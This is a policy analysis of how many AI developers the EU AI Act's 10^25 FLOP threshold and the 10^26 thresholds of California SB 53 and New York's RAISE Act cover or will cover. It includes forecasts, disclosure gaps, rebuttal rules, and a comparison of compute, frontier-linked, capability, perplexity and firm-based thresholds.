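The only evidence from 2026 for the 10^25 FLOP threshold is indirect. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass this EU threshold in the coming months. That is compatible with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 32 models passing it during the year, though "tens" could mean anywhere from 20 to 90.

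The forecasts' inputs are easier to check than their results. Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026, slightly faster than the 2.25-fold a year that Dean assumes. Dean also assumes that the share in use for AI grows 1.5-fold each year, which can't hold for long. Four years of that growth would make the share five times as large, which is possible only if it starts at 20 per cent or less.

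The training share of 40 per cent also looks high. Research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments, which Kumar and Manning count separately from training. An error here has only a modest effect, because in the simplified formula, halving the training compute halves the largest run and removes about 5 new models a year (15 × log₁₀ 2).

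As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 3 used in February 2025. Growth of 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, the rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, would bring the largest run to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, sixteen times Grok 4's compute. Either developers have stopped making single runs much larger, or they have made larger ones without disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate their size.

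AI companies certainly had enough chips to train a model larger than Grok 4. Half of the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have performed about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40 per cent of peak speed. But even if Grok 4 were still the largest model, the simplified formula would give 25 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 instead of 32, and 10 above 10^26 instead of 17. Adding these to the medians for the end of 2025 would give totals of about 70 models above 10^25 FLOP and 17 above 10^26, both within the forecast's intervals.

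### What missing disclosure does to the comparison

Developers have become less open since the forecasts came out. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Information about computing resources was one of the main gaps.

This lowers the observed counts, and probably lowers them most at 10^26 FLOP, because the firms most able to train such models are among those that disclose the least. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have no numerical estimate of training compute. Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources, and some may exceed 10^26 FLOP without being counted as such. Another 22 models were probably below 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. So even in mid-2025, the number of models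 above 10^25 FLOP could have been as high as 55.

Analyses that use the data also leave out models without a compute estimate. The chart *Computation used to train notable AI models* (Mathieu, Giattino and colleagues, 2023), for example, gives no value for them. A reader of such a chart could easily think there are few large models when developers have just not disclosed their compute.

Estimates can also err in the other direction. Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

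Many models are close enough to the threshold that such errors could change whether they pass it. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For one of them, Inflection-2.5, the developer's statement implies 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if taken literally. Epoch AI assumed that the model had used at least 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

The method overstates the compute of efficient models, so it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Nor did Epoch AI use it for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because much of their performance comes from computing for longer on each answer. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so Epoch AI's best substitute for disclosure is least useful for them.

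### Opposite effects of hardware and algorithms

Neither forecast includes better algorithms as an input. Epoch AI left them out because it had little evidence about how they affect investment. This may be a reasonable simplification for predicting how many models will pass a FLOP threshold. But it makes the forecasts less useful to a regulator who cares about what the models can do, because that depends on algorithms as well as compute.

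Cheaper hardware and larger budgets push developers over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let them reach a given capability without passing it.

Suppose that a developer can afford a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of the EU threshold, and that its budget never changes. If hardware price-performance improves 1.37 times a year, the developer can afford 10^25 FLOP after

t = ln 2 / ln 1.37 = 2.2 years

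At Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49 times a year, the developer would pass the threshold in 1.7 years. If it also doubled its budget every year, it could do so in about eight months.

A capability that needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, twice the threshold, will need only 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year if algorithms improve threefold each year. It will fall below the threshold after about eight months. That would take fourteen months at the low end of the range of estimates (1.8-fold a year) and five months at the high end (5.3-fold a year).

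The table puts the two together for the developer with the fixed budget.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute the developer can afford (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Compute the capability needs (FLOP) | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^23 |
| Can the developer reach the capability? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
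| Is its largest possible run above 10^25 FLOP? | No | No | No | Yes |

The developer reaches the capability after about a year but cannot pass the threshold for more than another year. At the start, a model with this capability would have been above the threshold. When the developer's training run passes the threshold, after 2.2 years, better algorithms make 10^25 FLOP as productive as 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP was at the start, so the law then applies to a model far stronger than the ones it originally covered.

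If better algorithms help small training runs less than large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, the developer will take longer to reach the capability. With efficiency growing 1.8 times a year, it would need about a year and a half instead of one, but the order of events would be the same.

Whether better algorithms also reduce the number of models above the threshold depends on what developers do with the compute they save. A developer that spends its whole budget on computation will use as much compute as before and get a better model. Its FLOP count depends on money and hardware, so the two forecasts don't need to account for algorithms in this case. A developer that wants only a particular capability will use less compute and may never pass the threshold. Better algorithms could also increase the number of large runs if spending on compute rises in response, as Epoch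 AI has argued.

GPT-5 shows that a leader can also make a stronger model without a larger pre-training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT generation had previously used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, it used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate is still well above 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-5 counts toward the total at the EU threshold either way, but a forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have wrongly included it in the total at 10^26.

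A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models from developers with less compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, which puts it above the EU threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is far more capable but used less than half as much compute in pre-training, so on pre-training compute alone it falls just below the threshold.

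## From counting models to counting regulated providers

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will have trained 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Those models would probably belong to about 35 developers, and the EU's AI Act might then cover about 25 firms. There would be far fewer covered firms than models mainly because the leading developers each have many models, while the law applies to firms. Some developers also stay out of the EU or could argue that their models aren't advanced enough to count. A few firms that never trained a large model from scratch may be covered because they modified someone else's. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, and their laws probably cover five to ten firms for now.

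### Several models per developer

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP come from 12 developers. That is an average of 2.75 each, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have at least five each. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu have two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco have one each.

The median forecast of 77 models at the end of 2026 would mean 28 developers if they average 2.75 models each, or 10 to 19 if they average four to eight. So far, only the three leading developers have four to eight models.

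The average has been rising, however. At the end of 2023 there were four such models from three developers: two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Inflection. By mid-2025 the number of models had grown about eightfold and the number of developers fourfold. This makes sense, because the leaders release new models every year and a newcomer can only enter once. If the same relation continues to hold,

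developers ≈ 12 × (models ÷ 33)^0.66

Doubling the number of models then adds about 58 per cent to the number of developers.

| Assumption | 77 models (end of 2026) | 165 models (end of 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models per developer | 10 developers | 21 developers |
| 4 models per developer | 19 | 41 |
| 2.75 models per developer | 28 | 60 |
| Developers grow more slowly than models, as in the formula | 21 | 35 |

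Two dates on a single list are weak evidence for a formula, and the true number of developers could well be higher. Epoch AI searched exhaustively only among companies known to have a lot of hardware, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance, and checked other developers briefly. So it is more likely to have missed a small developer's only large model than another model from OpenAI. Entry at this level is also fairly cheap, since a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed.

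### How the EU threshold works

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

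The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider should estimate a model's training compute, to within 30 per cent, before the main pre-training run begins. Once it knows that the model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

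The total includes pre-training, later training and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any teacher model used in distillation.

These rules could decide whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro reaches the threshold, since its pre-training fell about 3 × 10^23 FLOP short. If training the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it doesn't count, the rest of its post-training would have to make up the difference. Writing a token and training on it takes about eight operations for each of the model's 49 billion active parameters, so closing the gap would take some 760 billion tokens. That is 190 times as much text as it takes to distil R1, so V4-Pro could be slightly below the threshold after all, though DeepSeek may have used far more text for it than distilling R1 takes.

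A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The provider bears the burden of proving that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end only if the Commission accepts the rebuttal. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify again.

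Rebuttal should get easier for smaller developers over time. The European Commission says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises with the frontier while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would probably be far behind the leaders, and its provider would have a good case for rebuttal. But each provider has to make its own case, and the Commission has to examine each one.

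The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. Designation could extend regulation to a developer like DeepSeek, whose methods produce strong models with relatively little compute.

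### Firms outside the EU market

The AI Act covers a foreign developer only if its model reaches the EU market. Selling access online, offering a chatbot or uploading the parameters to a public site can each be enough, if the developer is acting commercially. Even internal use counts when it is essential to a service for other people in the EU. A Chinese firm that publishes an open-weight model is therefore probably covered if the model is above the threshold.

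A developer can avoid being a model's provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Any company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. If ten European companies did this with the same model, it would have ten providers instead of one.

Four of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list are Chinese or Saudi, so at most about a third of developers are likely to stay outside the AI Act. Some of those that act as if the Act doesn't cover them may in fact be covered. The Act requires providers of all general-purpose models, including those well below 10^25 FLOP, to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Huawei,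 all of which had recently released models.

### Older models, corporate groups and open licences

The European Commission confirms that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to practically every model on Epoch AI's list, which dates from mid-2025. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, also has the extra two years, but OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, does not.

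The delay removes few firms from the count, because a developer with even one newer model above the threshold is already covered. Inflection, whose two listed models date from 2023 and 2024, may be an exception. The delay will no longer affect the count by the end of 2028.

The delay may cover newer products than the date suggests, because the Commission treats everything a provider builds from the same pre-training run as a single model, before and after release. A provider could therefore improve an old model through reinforcement learning and still have until August 2027 to comply. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a pre-trained base, would count as one model.

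Corporate groups make little difference to the number of regulated providers in the EU. Google DeepMind's models reach customers under Google's name, and Epoch AI already counts the two as one developer. SpaceX's takeover of xAI did not change the number of providers.

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not if they are classified as having systemic risk. An open-weight developer such as Moonshot therefore could not avoid the Act's heaviest duties, which apply to models with systemic risk, by releasing its parameters.

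### Firms that modify other developers' models

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that they did not train, and the number of providers would rise sharply if each of these companies counted as one. The European Commission expects a company that modifies a model to become a provider only in exceptional cases. Under its test, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

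A third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs around $26 million at the prices above. For a systemic-risk model whose training compute is unknown, reaching the threshold costs only about $7 million, so a firm can become a provider more cheaply by modifying such a model than by modifying Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold. DoorDash spent at least $5,000 on each of its Chinese model families, and $5,000 buys about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/1,400 of the lower threshold.

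Large-scale reinforcement learning could change this. Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam probably used several times 10^24 FLOP. A firm that applied the same training to a downloaded systemic-risk model might well pass the one-third test. It would then have to notify the European Commission and meet the duties for such models, but its paperwork would only have to cover the modification. The Commission thinks few modifications meet the test now but expects the number to grow.

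The one-third test leaves a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a firm downloads a model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^24 of its own. The total is above 10^25, but the firm added only about a tenth of the original compute, so it normally wouldn't become the provider. The original developer's model is still below the threshold. Neither firm would have the duties that apply to a systemic-risk model unless the Commission designated one of the models or decided that the modification had changed the original significantly. The Commission could decide the latter because the one-third test is only indicative.

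### California and New York

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer is covered once it begins training such a model, so it can have duties before it releases anything. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold. A firm that modifies another developer's model becomes a "frontier developer" only if it uses that much compute itself, a much higher threshold than the EU's one-third test.

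SB 53 has a second tier for "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a rich parent company can't avoid the tier by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Every frontier developer has some disclosure duties, and the large ones must also publish a company-wide safety framework.

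The revenue test probably excludes few firms. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, and most companies that can afford this have large revenue or belong to a group that does. The main exception is a well-funded newcomer without customers. Even if it had the most capable model in the world, it would stay in the lower tier until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

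New York's RAISE Act will cover nearly the same firms when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repealed and replaced the original article. The original defined large developers by their compute. The new version instead uses California's revenue test of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

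MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's law also exempts academic research and covers only models developed or operated in the state. Neither limit is likely to exclude a leading developer, because universities working alone made only one of the 95 notable models of 2025, and a large commercial developer would find it hard to keep its model out of New York.

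Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The number is plausible, but the reasoning is doubtful. Brookings also says that no existing model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both exceed it. The Brookings estimate therefore looks more like a count of large AI companies than of developers that have passed the threshold, and the companies it names don't include xAI, for which the evidence is strongest.

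### Official numbers

No official count of the providers with systemic-risk models appears to be public. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement but did not give the number of notifications. The Commission's AI Office seems to have a working list, because Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office put extra questions to providers of systemic-risk models when it sent its first formal requests in August 2026.

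The closest thing to an official estimate comes from the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In a statement that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter "assuming only about 5-15 providers" would have the duties it covers. The chairs based this working assumption on the legal definition, which refers to the most advanced models, and not on a count of firms above 10^25 FLOP. They warned that this compute threshold might soon stop matching the definition, since estimates pointed to hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years.

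The number of signatories is public, but it is not a count of regulated providers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, so at most 22 firms have signed that chapter. According to the Commission, a firm can sign it without having or planning a systemic-risk model. A covered firm can also decline to sign and show in another way that it complies.

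Of the developers on Epoch AI's list, only Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed. Meta, Nvidia and all three Chinese developers with listed models have not. The signatories also include Amazon and Microsoft, which may have trained models above 10^25 FLOP without disclosing it, and many smaller firms that almost certainly haven't trained any that large.

### An illustrative range

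The table below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with the developer counts calculated earlier and applies the EU's rules one at a time, rounding to whole firms at each step. The low case assumes that a third of developers stay out of the EU, the middle case a sixth, and the high case none. The low and middle cases each exclude one firm in 2026 because all its large models are old.

Rebuttals are the hardest part to guess. In 2026 they succeed for a fifth of the remaining firms in the low case, a tenth in the middle case and none in the high case. By 2028 more of the models above 10^25 FLOP will be far behind the frontier, so the share rises to a half in the low case and a quarter in the middle case. The number of modifiers is also a guess.

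| | 2026: low | 2026: middle | 2026: high | 2028: low | 2028: middle | 2028: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 21 | 28 | 21 | 35 | 60 |
| Those in the EU market | 7 | 18 | 28 | 14 | 29 | 60 |
| After leaving out firms with only older models | 6 | 17 | 28 | 14 | 29 | 60 |
| After successful rebuttals | 5 | 15 | 28 | 7 | 22 | 60 |
| After adding modifiers | **5** | **16** | **30** | **7** | **25** | **65** |

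In the middle case, the number of models more than doubles between 2026 and 2028, but the number of providers grows by only about 50%. The 2026 figure of 16 providers is close to the top of the range that the Code's chairs assumed. By 2028 the middle case is well above that range, and only the low case, in which half of the remaining providers rebut the presumption, stays within it.

All three cases use the median forecast of the number of models, which is also uncertain: the 90 per cent interval for 2026 is 51 to 119 models. Under the middle case's formula, that interval would mean 16 to 28 developers before any legal filter. Varying the number of models per developer gives a wider range of 10 to 28 developers.

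For the 10^26 threshold in California and New York, the same formula gives about 10 developers at the end of 2026, based on the median forecast of 24 models. Published estimates confirm only two developers above the threshold, xAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and Meta have had more than enough chips to train a model that large. For 2028, the forecast of 81 models gives about 22 developers, with a range from 10 if each has eight models to 29 if each has 2.75. If there are about 22, the American laws will cover more firms in 2028 than the AI Act does in the middle case for 2026.

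## How the choice of threshold sets the number of regulated firms

The number of regulated firms depends on what a law's threshold measures as well as where it is set. An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. A frontier-connected threshold is a share of the compute used in the largest training run so far, so it rises whenever a larger run takes place. A capability threshold is a score on a test. An entity-based threshold depends on a characteristic of the firm, such as revenue or research spending, rather than on the model. As computing gets more efficient, these thresholds cover increasingly different sets of firms.

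### Six developers under four rules

This section uses six hypothetical developers as examples. Alder has the best model, and Birch is a close rival. Cedar publishes open-weight models and trains them so efficiently that it matches the results of an average developer with ten times its compute. Dogwood is a large company with other businesses and rather inefficient training methods. Elm is a new laboratory with wealthy investors and no product yet. Fir is a small firm that can spend about $10 million on a training run.

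Every year, better algorithms triple the effective compute that all six firms get from each FLOP. Ten times as much effective compute adds 13 points to a model's capability score. Alder, Birch and Elm quadruple their largest run every year, so their scores rise by 14 points a year, about the recent pace at the real frontier. Cedar's largest run grows 2.8-fold a year and Dogwood's doubles. Fir's budget never changes, so its runs grow only as fast as hardware improves.

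In each cell, the value before the arrow is for now and the value after it is for two years later.

| Developer | Largest run (10^26 FLOP) | Annual revenue ($ billion) | Capability score | Above 10^26 FLOP? | At least a tenth of the largest run? | Score of 150 or more? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 20 → 320 | 50 → 200 | 170 → 198 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
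| Birch | 10 → 160 | 30 → 100 | 166 → 194 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes |
| Cedar | 0.5 → 4 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 162 → 186 | No → yes | No → no | Yes → yes | No → no |
| Dogwood | 1.5 → 6 | 40 → 45 | 149 → 169 | Yes → yes | No → no | No → yes | Yes → yes |
| Elm | 4 → 64 | 0 → 2 | 161 → 189 | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | Yes → yes | No → yes |
| Fir | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 136 → 152 | No → no | No → no | No → yes | No → no |
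| **Firms covered** | | | | **4 → 5** | **3 → 3** | **4 → 6** | **3 → 4** |

All four rules cover Alder and Birch, so the choice among them matters only for the other four firms. Cedar now has a slightly better model than Elm, but the two compute rules cover Elm and leave Cedar out. In two years Fir will have a better model than Dogwood has today, trained with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below even the EU's threshold, and only the capability rule will cover Fir.

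The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on whether they measure the developer, the cost of making the model, the model itself or its impact. Both compute rules in the table are cost thresholds, and none of the rules measures impact. An impact threshold might count users. The AI Act does this in a small way, since the European Commission can consider whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU when deciding whether to designate it. Cheaper training would barely change the number of firms above a user threshold, because finding customers is a different problem from training a model. But a model has no users before its release, so the threshold can't trigger duties until then.

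### A fixed amount of compute

An absolute threshold is the easiest of the four to apply, since a developer can estimate its training compute in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that this timing matters because people often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen it.

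Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. In their scheme, a developer whose model passes the threshold would mainly have to notify the authorities and test the model, and the results would help decide which safeguards it needs. Including a harmless model would lead to some unnecessary testing, whereas missing a dangerous one might mean that nobody tests it at all. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low, and a low threshold covers more firms every year.

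Other defenders of compute thresholds make more modest claims. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them imperfect but one of the best options. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that they limit the burden of regulation more than any other tool, because developers below the threshold have no extra duties. The article was partly a response to California governor Gavin Newsom, who had asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of its cost.

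Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and access to tools can improve a model with little extra training compute, so small new models often beat larger old ones. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), also says that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy analyst Dean Ball expects trouble with thresholds for an economic reason, which is that compute costs money and developers try to reduce their costs whether or not anyone regulates them.

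Hooker and Heim are probably both right, but about different models. Mertens and colleagues found that compute tracks capability much more closely at the frontier than further down, so a threshold is a fairly good filter near the frontier and a poor one far below it. An absolute threshold therefore becomes a worse filter as the frontier advances. The largest known training run now uses about fifty times as much compute as the EU's threshold, so Hooker's objection applies to that threshold much more strongly today than when the EU chose it.

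Counting the FLOP is also difficult. A developer may restart a failed run from an earlier point, or train on text that another of its models wrote. If a model keeps learning after its release, it is not obvious when training ends. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting everything that went into a project, except open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society, because developers could otherwise leave large parts of the work out of the total. The European Commission's rules are narrower and exclude failed experiments and the training of teacher models. Excluding failed experiments has some justification, because the compute they use may do nothing for the final model. But distillation clearly improves a model, so excluding the teacher's training leaves a gap in the count.

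A general threshold can also miss specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for general-purpose models and 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data. A separate threshold for specialised models adds few regulated firms, but someone has to decide in advance which specialities are dangerous.

### Whether the EU's threshold is out of date

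Experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so as of April 2026. Bertuzzi said that month that the threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier.

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Commission writes itself. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators this way. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, or six if they ask for more time.

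The act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to change it. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it pushes more ordinary models over the line, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if legislators were worried about a fixed level of ability, such as GPT-4's. However, the act's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, and on that reading the threshold should go up.

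If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the list of developers above it would shrink, then return to about its earlier length in roughly two years. In the previous section's middle estimates, 21 developers are above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and about 10 are above 10^26. By the end of 2028, about 22 are above 10^26. Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, would probably drop off the list for a while, since neither of its listed models has a compute estimate above 10^26.

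There are also reasons to keep the threshold unchanged. A firm planning a training run needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes, and Bertuzzi presents the dispute partly as a conflict between adaptability and legal predictability. Providers of weaker models can already try to rebut the presumption. If the Commission raised the threshold, it could still designate a particularly strong model below it, but it would have to find that model and justify the designation itself.

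The 10^25 threshold appears to have survived the 2026 amendments to the AI Act unchanged. The Commission started enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, so providers now have to use that threshold. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a response to an early version of the California report, the Institute for Law & AI expected that legislators would have to revise specific thresholds as technology advanced, and considered numerical thresholds especially likely to become obsolete.

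### A line that moves with the frontier

Belfield says the common threshold of 10^26 FLOP was always meant to rise over time so that it would affect only a few systems. A frontier-connected threshold does this automatically. If everyone benefits equally from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, the number of covered firms need not change. In the table it stays at three. Kumar and Manning similarly forecast a nearly constant number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run.

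To set a threshold relative to the largest training run, a regulator must know the size of that run, and outsiders don't. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is so uncertain that one tenth of it could be anything from about 2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The law would have to make the leading developers report their compute. The regulator would also have to publish a figure, perhaps once a year, because a smaller firm would need to know the threshold before starting a run and can't find out how much compute its rivals used.

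Firms can also drop off the list while their models remain just as dangerous. Suppose that Alder's next run is six times as large as its last, and nobody else trains anything new. The threshold rises to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and Birch and Elm are no longer covered. A law could avoid this by keeping a model on the list once it has qualified, but then the number of covered models would grow again, and over time the number of firms probably would too.

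Cedar is a more serious case because its model is only a few months behind Alder's, yet a frontier-connected rule will never cover it. This is because Cedar's largest run grows 2.8-fold a year while the threshold grows fourfold. Real developers with efficient methods, such as DeepSeek, are in a similar position.

### Measured capability

A law could test what models can do instead of relying on a proxy. This would include Cedar immediately and leave out Dogwood until its model was good enough to matter. With a fixed passing score, however, the list grows faster than under any other rule, because better hardware and better algorithms both help developers reach that score. All six firms' models score above 150 after two years. If the threshold instead stayed 20 points below the best score, the rule would cover Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm both now and in two years.

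A test can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. A model that does well on public benchmarks may be much weaker on private ones, as the evidence on open-weight models suggests. A single general score can also hide a dangerous capability in one area. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think one purpose of regulation is to settle such questions, so it would be unwise to make coverage depend on the answers.

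They also point out that if finding a dangerous capability brings a firm under regulation, the firm has a reason not to look for it. Governments currently depend on developers for much of what they know about these risks, so they could end up less informed. Outside testing would help, but only if the tester can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a US proposal for mandatory tests before release. It concluded that the rule would constrain developers only to the extent that the government's evaluator had the capacity to test on time, because developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

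OpenAI has suggested a yardstick that needs no exam questions. At the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The proposed measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which is the loss from earlier sections in another form:

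perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token, in natural logarithms. Lower loss and lower perplexity mean better predictions. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

Altman and Brockman were writing about how fast the frontier should move, not which firms a law should cover. Perplexity still has some advantages for deciding which firms to cover. Developers already track loss throughout training, so a firm would know when it was nearing the threshold. Better algorithms reduce perplexity, as extra compute does, so Cedar could not avoid the rule just by training efficiently. For the same reason, the number of firms reaching a fixed perplexity would grow in much the same way as the number reaching a fixed test score.

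Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures, an offer to collaborate and several objections. Kaplan argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, and the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 supports this. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For instance, a developer might leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would make perplexity worse without making the model much weaker at anything else.

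Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This seems right if the measure covers only pre-training, because a developer at the limit could still pay for improvements it doesn't count. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different private samples of code, so a regulator would need a common sample that no developer had seen. Perplexity could be a useful warning sign alongside training compute, but on its own it would miss reinforcement learning, the kind of training that has recently mattered most.

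### Rules for firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI developers as organisations. Their sample trigger would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plan to do so in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems.

Part of their argument is that models change too quickly to be a good thing to regulate. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, the same month that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The smaller model, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but was better at programming than many frontier models. The list of firms with frontier models changes far more slowly, and a legislator without technical training can follow it.

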